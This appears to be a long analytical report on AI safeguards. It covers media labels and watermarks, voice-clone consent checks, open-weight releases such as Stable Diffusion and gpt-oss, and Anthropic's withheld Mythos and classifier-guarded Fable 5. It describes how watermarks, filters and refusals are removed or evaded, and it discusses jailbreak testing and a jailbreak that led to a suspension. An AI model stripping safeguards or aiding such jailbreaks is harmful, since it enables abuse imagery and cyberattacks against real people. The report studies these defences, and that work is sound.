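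Each tool also covers only its own company's content, so a journalist with a suspicious video may have to try several. Ordinary edits can also make the tools fail. The broadcasters' association EBU (2026) found that Google's tool failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. It also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that its watermark was designed to survive common edits but that heavy cropping could remove it.

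### Labels on misleading posts and political ads

Indicator's testers uploaded files from well-known generators without trying to hide where the files came from. People who want to deceive viewers can choose an unmarked generator or remove the mark, so platforms probably label their posts less often.

In October 2025, the fact-checking group Science Feedback and its partners found that most misleading AI posts on major platforms had no visible label. They drew random samples of posts from six platforms in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia, giving more weight to posts that more people had seen, and professional fact-checkers reviewed them. *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports that 24% of the misleading posts on TikTok and 19% of those on YouTube contained AI-generated images or video. Across all six platforms, only 16.5% of the misleading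 AI posts carried a visible label, and most of the labelled ones were on TikTok. Even if every viewer noticed and believed those labels, they could have corrected the impression left by only about one misleading AI post in six.

Political advertisers also often leave out disclosures. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had identified 164 ads made or enhanced with AI by early September 2026 (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October it had counted 220, and spending on them had reached at least $137 million (Greenwood, *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). More than 70% of the AI videos had no disclaimer or disclosure (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

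The true share is probably higher, because ads that disclose their use of AI are the easiest for researchers to find. But the count includes ads that AI only enhanced, some of which wouldn't mislead anyone. Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, that state disclosure laws hadn't solved the problem. Metadata is also little use against a television ad, because viewers have no file to inspect and depend on the campaign or the broadcaster to disclose the use of AI.

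### Whether labels change what viewers believe

According to the Post, Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo and Arosha Bandara of the Open University found that labelling content as AI-generated was an effective way to inform people that it was fake.

Labels can also affect belief in posts that don't have them. In an experiment, Pennycook and colleagues (2020) put warnings on some false news headlines and left others unmarked. Readers believed the marked headlines less but believed the unmarked false ones slightly more, apparently because they assumed somebody had checked them. The experiment used fact-checkers' warnings on headlines, so the effect of AI labels on video could be larger or smaller.

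A missing label is stronger evidence that a video is genuine when the platform labels a larger share of its AI videos. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-generated and the platform labels a third of them, as the five platforms did in Indicator's first audit. That leaves about 133 AI videos among 933 unlabelled ones, or 14%. Without any labels the figure would have been 20%, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a video is genuine. If the platform labelled 67% of the AI videos, the figure would fall to about 8%. At 95% it would be just over 1%, and a viewer could reasonably treat every unlabelled video as genuine.

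Maurice Jakesch, a computational social scientist at Bauhaus University in Weimar, told Indicator that inconsistent labelling "may have unexpected consequences on online trust". Viewers could also stop believing anything. Bandara worries that people will distrust all video and photography until someone can prove it is real.

### Consent checks for cloned voices

Voice-cloning companies can prevent some misuse before there is any recording to label, by checking that the speaker has agreed. Microsoft recommended such a check for VALL-E in 2023. In March 2025 the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six commercial products for *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* and concluded that four lacked basic protections.

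Investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo only asked them to tick a box or make a similar statement to confirm they had the right to clone it. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the investigators easily got around this by playing existing audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported. Descript had the best check, requiring a recording of the speaker reading a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service.

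A fraudster needs only one service with a weak check. Even if Descript's check worked perfectly, they could still have used one of the four companies that used a tick-box. The investigators had permission to use the voice, so the test measured how easy the checks were to pass, not how often fraudsters passed them.

A tick-box may help a company show that a user broke its rules, but it does not stop someone who is willing to lie. OpenAI relied on a similar statement when it let Sora's users upload photographs of other people, but it also applied stricter content filters. Consumer Reports wants companies to add a technical check of the speaker's consent, and thinks that products with minimal safeguards may already break American consumer protection law. Companies could do more than ask for a tick, since Lyrebird was already making users read particular phrases aloud in 2019.

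### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (2025), Alexios Mantzarlis describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" with regulators. Developers are more or less free to build general-purpose AI tools, and in return they must invest in helping people recognise the tools' output. Developers benefit on release day, while viewers have to wait until other companies have spent money on reading the marks and showing labels.

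Platforms have mixed reasons to act on the marks. Labels may protect a platform's reputation and help it meet its legal duties, but they can also make popular videos less appealing. Misleading content can be profitable. Science Feedback found that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to earn money from the platform, compared with 90% of credible ones. In its samples, a low-credibility channel got about eleven times as many interactions per post as a credible channel with the same number of followers.

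Companies that make image generators have mixed incentives too. The Maastricht researchers suggest that large companies mark images partly because marks help them keep AI images out of their training data and off their own platforms. This fits their finding that most large developers used hidden marks but only two of the ten showed a visible label. Customers often want images that don't look AI-made, and a company that charges for unmarked images earns more from the people who most want to avoid a mark. Several smaller companies charged for removing the label, and OpenAI similarly reserved downloads without a watermark for its most expensive Sora plan.

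Small developers may bear a disproportionate share of the cost of marking content. The EU's rules require whoever provides the finished app to mark its content, and that may be a tiny company using a much larger company's model. The Maastricht researchers argue that the model's developer should build the watermark in, since there are few such developers and each could protect hundreds of apps. That would also make regulators' work easier.

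Platforms will soon have less choice about whether to act on the marks, at least in California. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that the state's AI Transparency Act will extend to large online platforms, sites that host AI systems and makers of recording devices in 2027 and 2028. State authorities will enforce these requirements with civil penalties, but a person deceived by an unlabelled video won't be able to sue under the act.

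## Open weights and safeguards that can be removed

OpenAI shut down the Sora app about a month after announcing the decision. If it had published Sora's weights, people could have kept making videos for as long as they liked. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that nobody can roll back all the copies of a model once its weights are public.

A developer can still publish a safer version and ask people to switch, much as a software maker issues a patch. But people install patches to protect themselves, while a model's safeguards protect others from the person running it. Honest users may take the update, but people who downloaded the model to misuse it have no reason to. If 95% of users switch and all the abusers are among the other 5%, the safeguard prevents none of the abuse. The harm formula should therefore use the adoption rate among abusers rather than among all users.

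A lab that publishes weights on the strength of a future safeguard therefore can't undo the release if the safeguard never works. Withholding a model that turns out to be harmless only delays its publication. After a release, the lab can still hope for protections that don't need the cooperation of the person running the model, such as a better identity check at a bank.

### The release of Stable Diffusion

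Stability AI, a London start-up, made the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion available to researchers in August 2022, then released the model to the public on 22 August. By the research release, more than 10,000 beta testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, and the model ran on a consumer graphics card with under 10 GB of memory.

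The public version came with a licence that prohibited unlawful and exploitative uses. It also included a classifier, on by default, that blocked sexual images. The developers' code added an invisible watermark to help viewers recognise the pictures as machine-made. *The Stable Signature* (2023) identifies the watermarking method as a freely available tool, which hides its signal in the frequencies that make up a picture.

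The classifier and the watermark were part of the program that ran the model, not the weights, so anyone with their own copy could switch them off. Stability AI wrote in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could "readily" adjust the classifier, and Parmy Olson reported in a Taipei Times column (2022) that they could remove it. In their model card, *Stable Diffusion v1-1*, the developers warned that the training data contained adult material and was not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms.

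Stability AI also promised to release tools to "reduce potential adverse outcomes", with partners it would name in the coming weeks, but it didn't say what the tools would do.

The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave Olson reasons for the release that had little to do with safeguards. He didn't want "a bunch of self-appointed people in Palo Alto" to control the technology. He expected 99% of users to have good intentions, and thought that fake images were coming anyway and that the public would learn to distrust pictures. Sifted reported that when critics complained about pornography and deepfakes, he replied that some people are "simply unpleasant and weird".

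Public scepticism was the main countermeasure Mostaque predicted. Like a watermark, it may help against a faked photograph of a politician, but it does much less for a woman whose face somebody has put into a sexual image, because the harm doesn't depend on anyone believing the picture is real.

### Evidence of abuse

Some users quickly began making pornography with Stable Diffusion, often of real people who hadn't consented, according to *Child sex abuse images generated by AI risk flooding the internet* (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, began receiving reports of AI-made material in early 2023. That September it examined 11,108 AI images from one dark web forum and confirmed that 2,978 broke UK law. Of those, 2,562 were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs, according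 to *‘Worst nightmares’ come true* (IWF, 2023).

The evidence linking these early images to open models is strong. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told O'Brien and Hadero that older, unfiltered versions of Stable Diffusion were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for people making such material. Dan Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, believed offenders were modifying open-source software and running it on their own computers, which he called "a much harder problem to fix" (quoted in CARE, 2023). He also thought developers of closed models, such as OpenAI with DALL-E, had been more successful at blocking misuse. Offenders thus mostly chose Stable Diffusion, whose developer couldn't stop them, even though hosted generators were available.

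The later totals are harder to interpret. In 2025 the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). Videos rose from 13 to 3,443. These figures imply that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,586. But the IWF found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

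These totals depend on where analysts look, and they don't show which model made each item. Stable Diffusion was built for still images, so its 2022 release can't explain the whole increase in video. AI material is still a small share of all the abuse imagery the charity handles, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). But the problem has lasted more than three years, and no safeguard added to later models has ended it.

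Deepfakes of adults have followed a similar course. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of open image models that people had adapted to depict a particular person. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of 2,000 variants examined more closely, 96% depicted women, and many had descriptions suggesting sexual use, which the hosting sites' rules forbid. The researchers deliberately generated no images, so the downloads show demand for the tools but not how many abusive images people made. Some variants were based on models other than Stable Diffusion, and new variants appeared faster after another company, Black Forest Labs, released its open model Flux in August 2024.

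### Stability AI's later pledges

Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion came out barely three months after the first version. Stability AI has since adopted child-safety principles drawn up with the charity Thorn and the group All Tech Is Human. It also uses the IWF's list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images.

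The company's safety page, *Stable Safety*, also describes technical measures. Stability AI filters prompts and outputs on its hosted services, but these filters don't affect copies on other people's machines. Its pledge on provenance metadata also covers only hosted services. In *Implications of AI for the Creative Process* (2023), a statement to Congress, Stability AI said it was "implementing" authenticity standards for its hosted applications, and the safety page still uses that word.

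The most useful pledge for open models is to remove unsafe images from the training data, because the effect stays in the weights. Stability AI limits this pledge to versions it developed "exclusively", which seems to leave out the original version, which it developed with the company Runway and researchers in Munich.

The cleaner versions didn't replace the old ones. Hawkins and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had more than 3 million downloads a month on one site. Most of those users may be harmless, but the downloads show that a developer's newer safeguards have little effect on which models people run.

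In February 2025 the UK government introduced a criminal offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to produce child sexual abuse images. The law can deter people whom a software update would never reach, but the police have to find offenders to enforce it. The IWF also wants the government to require companies to test and safeguard their models before release.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

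OpenAI did much more testing before it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, in August 2025. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release for further safety tests, noting that the company couldn't pull the weights back afterwards.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, argued that refusal rates are the wrong measure because a determined attacker won't use the model as released. The team at OpenAI therefore played the part of an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch.

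The team made private versions of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, that almost never refused, and found that removing refusals didn't have to reduce general ability. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, to see whether either would reach the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, that level means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

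| Test | Result for the deliberately harmful versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own biology tests | Below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one, where the lead was one point |
| Outside biology tests by SecureBio | About level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Below human experts |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Below o3, with little or no gain from the extra training |
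| Attacks on five simulated networks | No successes without hints, as for o3 |

OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and reached the same conclusion about gpt-oss. The company also found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

The model's refusals did not contribute to this result. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it declined to answer, while the altered version beat the experts' score. OpenAI argued for release on the grounds that the model would not be dangerous enough to withhold even without its safeguards, and a lab can test that claim in advance.

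A better-equipped attacker might still get more out of the model than the test did, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools simple. They didn't give rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The comparison with o3 also calls for some caution. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model that scores near o3 might be one generation from that threshold.

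Outside researchers have criticised this kind of evidence more generally. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm a model will do later, after others have modified it, and recommends further evaluations when circumstances change. Further evaluations would have limited value for gpt-oss, because evaluators could warn defenders about a worrying result but couldn't recall the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) separately objects that developers who mention filtering their training data, including OpenAI, haven't explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the effect.

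OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. The halving made no visible difference. o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that was trained without the halving, did about equally well in biology.

### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* tested a more thorough version of the same idea. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and the others on text without material related to biological threats.

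The filter worked in two stages. Software first searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and passed about 92% of documents because they contained too few of them. A small language model then identified which of the rest were really about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter variant skipped the second stage and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the total.

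The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge but scored no better than chance on one form of the biology test. Most of this ignorance remained after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related scientific text, whereas attackers had undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated articles also left the filtered models unchanged, but it quickly weakened circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material.

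O'Brien and colleagues found, however, that a filtered model can use dangerous information supplied with the question. They point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model much, though a model that explains the document could still help a beginner. Circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack they tried.

The attack was also much smaller than OpenAI's. It took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the study doesn't show that filtering would hold against a million-dollar effort. The models were small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to plan or carry out laboratory work.

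Filtering probably works better for biology than for images, because a model needs a lot of text to learn virology, while people can adapt an image model to a new face with a few pictures. Hawkins and colleagues note that fine-tuning makes it difficult for developers of open models to prevent deepfakes completely. In either case the developer has to filter before training, so a lab that has already published a model can apply the method only to its next one.

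### What a single release adds

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology. They think openness benefits innovation, competition, transparency and the distribution of power. The customisation that makes open models useful also makes them hard to monitor.

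*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of their framework. The table applies these steps to the two releases above.

| Step | Stable Diffusion and sexual images | gpt-oss and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the threat | People making abusive images at home | A novice making a known biological threat |
| Assess the risk without the open model | Photo editing took skill, and hosted generators blocked much misuse | Other open models had similar scores |
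| Assess existing defences | Laws against abuse imagery and services that remove it | Outside the scope of OpenAI's tests |
| Show the marginal risk | Offenders preferred the open model | A small gain over other open models |
| Judge how hard it is to defend against | Nobody can filter a private copy | Refusals don't last, so defence must come from outside the model |
| State the uncertainty | Later counts don't identify the model | Stronger training might reveal more ability |

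Kapoor and colleagues found that research on threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons was too limited to establish the marginal risk of open models, and that researchers who disagreed had often examined different steps in assessing that risk. These findings are a fair objection to calling open models dangerous just because they can answer a dangerous question.

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger, Dreksler and colleagues accept that openness has usually done more good than harm. But they argue that some highly capable models may soon carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits, and that developers shouldn't open-source those models, at least initially. They suggest pursuing the aims of openness in other ways, such as giving outside researchers access without publishing the weights.

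The two positions conflict mainly when evidence is missing. If a lab must have proof of marginal risk before it withholds a model, that proof may come only after people have been harmed. With Stable Diffusion, the first systematic count of abuse images came fourteen months after release. Release, unlike withholding, can't be reversed, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence of safety first when the possible harm is severe. The gpt-oss tests show that a developer can produce such evidence, though only one with OpenAI's resources could have run them on that scale.

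Wallace and colleagues recommend considering the total risk as well as the marginal risk, because small increases in risk add up over a series of open releases.

### How long withholding helps

O'Brien and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that open models trailed closed ones by six to twelve months. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best public closed ones. A leading lab that keeps its weights private can therefore expect to delay open access to a capability by months rather than years, unless open developers filter out the dangerous part.

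That may be long enough for defenders with a specific task, such as patching a flaw, if they start at once, but it is probably too short to change laws or public habits.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends the most intensive checks for open releases that are more capable than the best closed models. That rule could miss a model like Stable Diffusion, which offenders preferred because they could run it without a filter. A model well behind the best closed ones can still be the first of its kind that nobody can switch off, so a lab should also compare it with other open models, as OpenAI did.

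## Claude Mythos and Fable: withholding a model until safeguards are ready

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

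Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Through Project Glasswing, these organisations would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software before other developers trained equally capable models. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Willison (2026) supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

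As countermeasures, Anthropic was counting on patches to strengthen the software that attackers might target and new safeguards to stop people from misusing the model. It made the safeguards a condition of wider release. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but wanted to eventually offer everyone models of similar ability ("Mythos-class" models). It would first try the safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model.

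Withholding the model until the safeguards were ready gave Anthropic a strong reason to finish them, because it couldn't sell such a model widely without them. But Anthropic didn't say how well the safeguards would have to work.

### The week before release

On 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a Mythos-class model. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more organisations, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the necessary safeguards.

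Seven days later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called robust enough for general use. It gave its Glasswing partners Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards.

The safeguards took Anthropic more than a week to build. They extended classifiers it already ran on earlier models, and in the month before launch it had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Outside testers had also been attacking them for weeks. The 2 June statement may have been out of date when Anthropic published it, or the company may have been waiting for test results. Outsiders couldn't tell, because Anthropic had published no pass-or-fail standard for the safeguards.

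### How Fable's classifiers work

Fable 5 relies mainly on misuse classifiers. At the June launch, Anthropic said they covered three areas:

- Cybersecurity, including finding and exploiting flaws and the other steps of an attack, such as moving from one machine on a network to the next.
- Biology and chemistry. Earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable's blocked most requests in both subjects, because Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow set was enough.
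- Distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model. A competitor could release the copy without any safeguards.

When a classifier detects a request in one of these areas, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Most of those sessions were probably harmless. Suppose Fable handled a million sessions a day, 50,000 of them fell back to Opus, and 100 involved a real attacker. Even if the classifiers caught every attacker, 99.8% of the fallbacks would affect users who weren't attackers. A detector of AI-written essays with that record would be useless for punishing students. But a false alarm here usually just gives the user an answer from a slightly weaker model, so Anthropic can tolerate many more of them. False alarms do more harm to biologists and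 security professionals, whose ordinary work sets off the classifiers constantly.

The false alarms are partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cybersecurity classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as one to build a chain of exploits. They also block ambiguous requests, such as one to find security flaws in a program, which could come from an attacker or from the program's owner. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and it made this margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

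The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. One that gets slightly past the classifiers may give the user only an answer from the probably harmless band, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A "narrow harmful" jailbreak produces one specific kind of dangerous help, so it is less serious than a universal one.

Because Fable is a hosted model, adoption of its safeguards in the harm formula is 100% on release day. No detector or watermark in the earlier sections came close to that. The remaining harm depends almost entirely on how often determined people get past the safeguards.

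### Tests of the safeguards

Anthropic first gave Fable a set of cyberattack tasks without trying to evade the classifiers, and the model made no progress. For this test, Anthropic set the classifiers to refuse requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, as they do in the public product. An attacker using the public product would still get whatever help Opus would give, but could get the same help by using Opus directly.

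In another test, an outside partner sent Fable single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and avoiding detection, some of them using one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable complied with none. Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that could make up to 400 attempts at a short task, starting again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable resisted this attacker better than earlier public models did, though not perfectly. Most of the tasks were much simpler than a real attack.

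An external bug bounty, which pays people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Other outside testers also found none for long, multi-step tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial testing period, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

A thousand hours of testing is not much compared with what a popular model gets after public release. If 10,000 people each spend one hour trying to jailbreak it in the first week, they do ten times as much testing as the bounty hunters did. The British result is probably more informative, since it came from a skilled team with little time, and it suggested that a well-funded attacker might eventually succeed.

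Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, so it aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. It therefore began to retain records of all use of Mythos-class models for 30 days, including use by business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests. Its defence of the release thus included a promise about future work, since it would have to keep finding new jailbreaks and repairing the classifiers.

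### The suspension

That promise was first tested within three days, when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, got Fable to identify some software flaws despite the classifiers. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026), a Tech Times article citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, alerted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued an order restricting the model. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models.

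The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company had seen a demonstration of the jailbreak technique, which found a few minor, known flaws. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

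After two weeks of further testing, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws Amazon had reported. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked no ability unique to Mythos.

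This is a more reliable kind of marginal-risk argument, because the comparison models were already public and anyone could repeat the test. But it leaves open whether the same technique would have worked on harder flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but the evidence it describes concerns the flaws covered in Amazon's report.

The government had some reason to act before it knew the answer, because a pause on a hosted model can be lifted, but the damage from an attacker using the model to break into a hospital can't be undone. The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders, at least until 26 June, when the government let some American organisations use it again. The defenders could presumably still use the older Mythos Preview, since the order didn't cover other models.

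### The repaired classifier

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and that access began to return the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model's answers might contain some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

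If attempts were independent and unlimited, blocking 99% of them would be weak protection, because someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In practice, repeats of the same trick will tend to fail for the same reason, and 100 blocked requests in a row should attract attention. Much of the protection therefore depends on Anthropic watching for such patterns and closing accounts.

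The repair made false alarms more common during routine programming, but Anthropic didn't say by how much. A programmer who asks for help with a crash may be fixing the same kind of bug that an attacker would exploit, so a classifier that covers more attacks will also interrupt more legitimate debugging.

According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension. Strong safeguards can still have a serious gap, though, and officials had no agreed way to judge how serious this one was.

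Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. Anthropic also opened a public channel for reporting jailbreaks and began setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock.

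The whole episode, from the order to the restored service, took 19 days. The developer of an open-weight model would have had no equivalent.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The classifiers protect against misuse of Anthropic's own model, but not of a similar model from a company with weaker safeguards. Anthropic expected such a model within six to twelve months of June. The countermeasure to that threat is patching, so Glasswing was an attempt to use the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

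The public had access to Fable 63 days after Glasswing began. At the time, Anthropic gave software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, so even flaws reported on the first day had not reached their deadline. Patches alone could not have justified releasing the model without classifiers, and Anthropic did not suggest they could.

Most of the evidence about patching comes from open-source software that Anthropic scanned itself. On Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, a "candidate" is anything the model marks as a possible flaw. Outside security firms check some candidates and report the real ones to the volunteers or companies that maintain the software. Anthropic reports others directly, without that check. It also keeps a separate ledger of individual findings, whose details it reveals only after the disclosure period ends.

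The security firm VulnCheck used the ledger for a harsh assessment, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which counted 217 flaws marked fixed. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked fixed. The table adds figures for May, which Openwall (2026) quoted from the dashboard at the time, and for September, from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

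| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reported to maintainers | Patched, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | No count |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 217 |

VulnCheck pointed out that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes in two months. The dashboard gained 208 over the same period. The German site KIberblick concluded in *Glasswing* (2026) that VulnCheck's criticism is partly right and partly based on a misreading of Anthropic's numbers. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) may explain the gap. The dashboard counts a patch once it is released, while the ledger keeps a flaw's details hidden until its disclosure period ends. A recently patched flaw may therefore still appear in the ledger as only reported.

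Even by the higher count, maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%. More than half of the reports were less than two months old, so the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May are a fairer test. If all 421 patches made by early September were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed about 26% of them after more than 90 days. Vendors have met Project Zero's 90-day deadline far more often.

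That comparison is unfair to Glasswing for two reasons. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Also, about 1,100 of the reports sent by May went out without the outside check, at the maintainers' request, so some of them didn't describe real flaws.

It is hard to say how many of the reported flaws weren't real. The security firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had assessed 25 of them by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may see better results. But Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave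 those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws.

Reviewing possible flaws now takes longer than finding them. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates but had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It responded by offering a free scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects. VulnCheck objects that this shifts the checking to the maintainers Glasswing had promised to help.

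Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Business customers using Anthropic's scanning product, which ran on a weaker public model, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

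*Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. The total comes from a survey that only some partners answered, and Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times larger. It is much bigger than the open-source effort's total, but it counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. The share fixed matters more for judging a release, but outsiders can't calculate it because partners often patch their software without announcing it.

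VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%, compared with about 1.4% of all flaws published in 2026. It takes this as evidence against the "danger narrative". But we would also expect few attacks if private reporting worked and patches arrived before attackers learned about the flaws. The figure is also weak evidence of what criminals would have done with Mythos, since they didn't have it.

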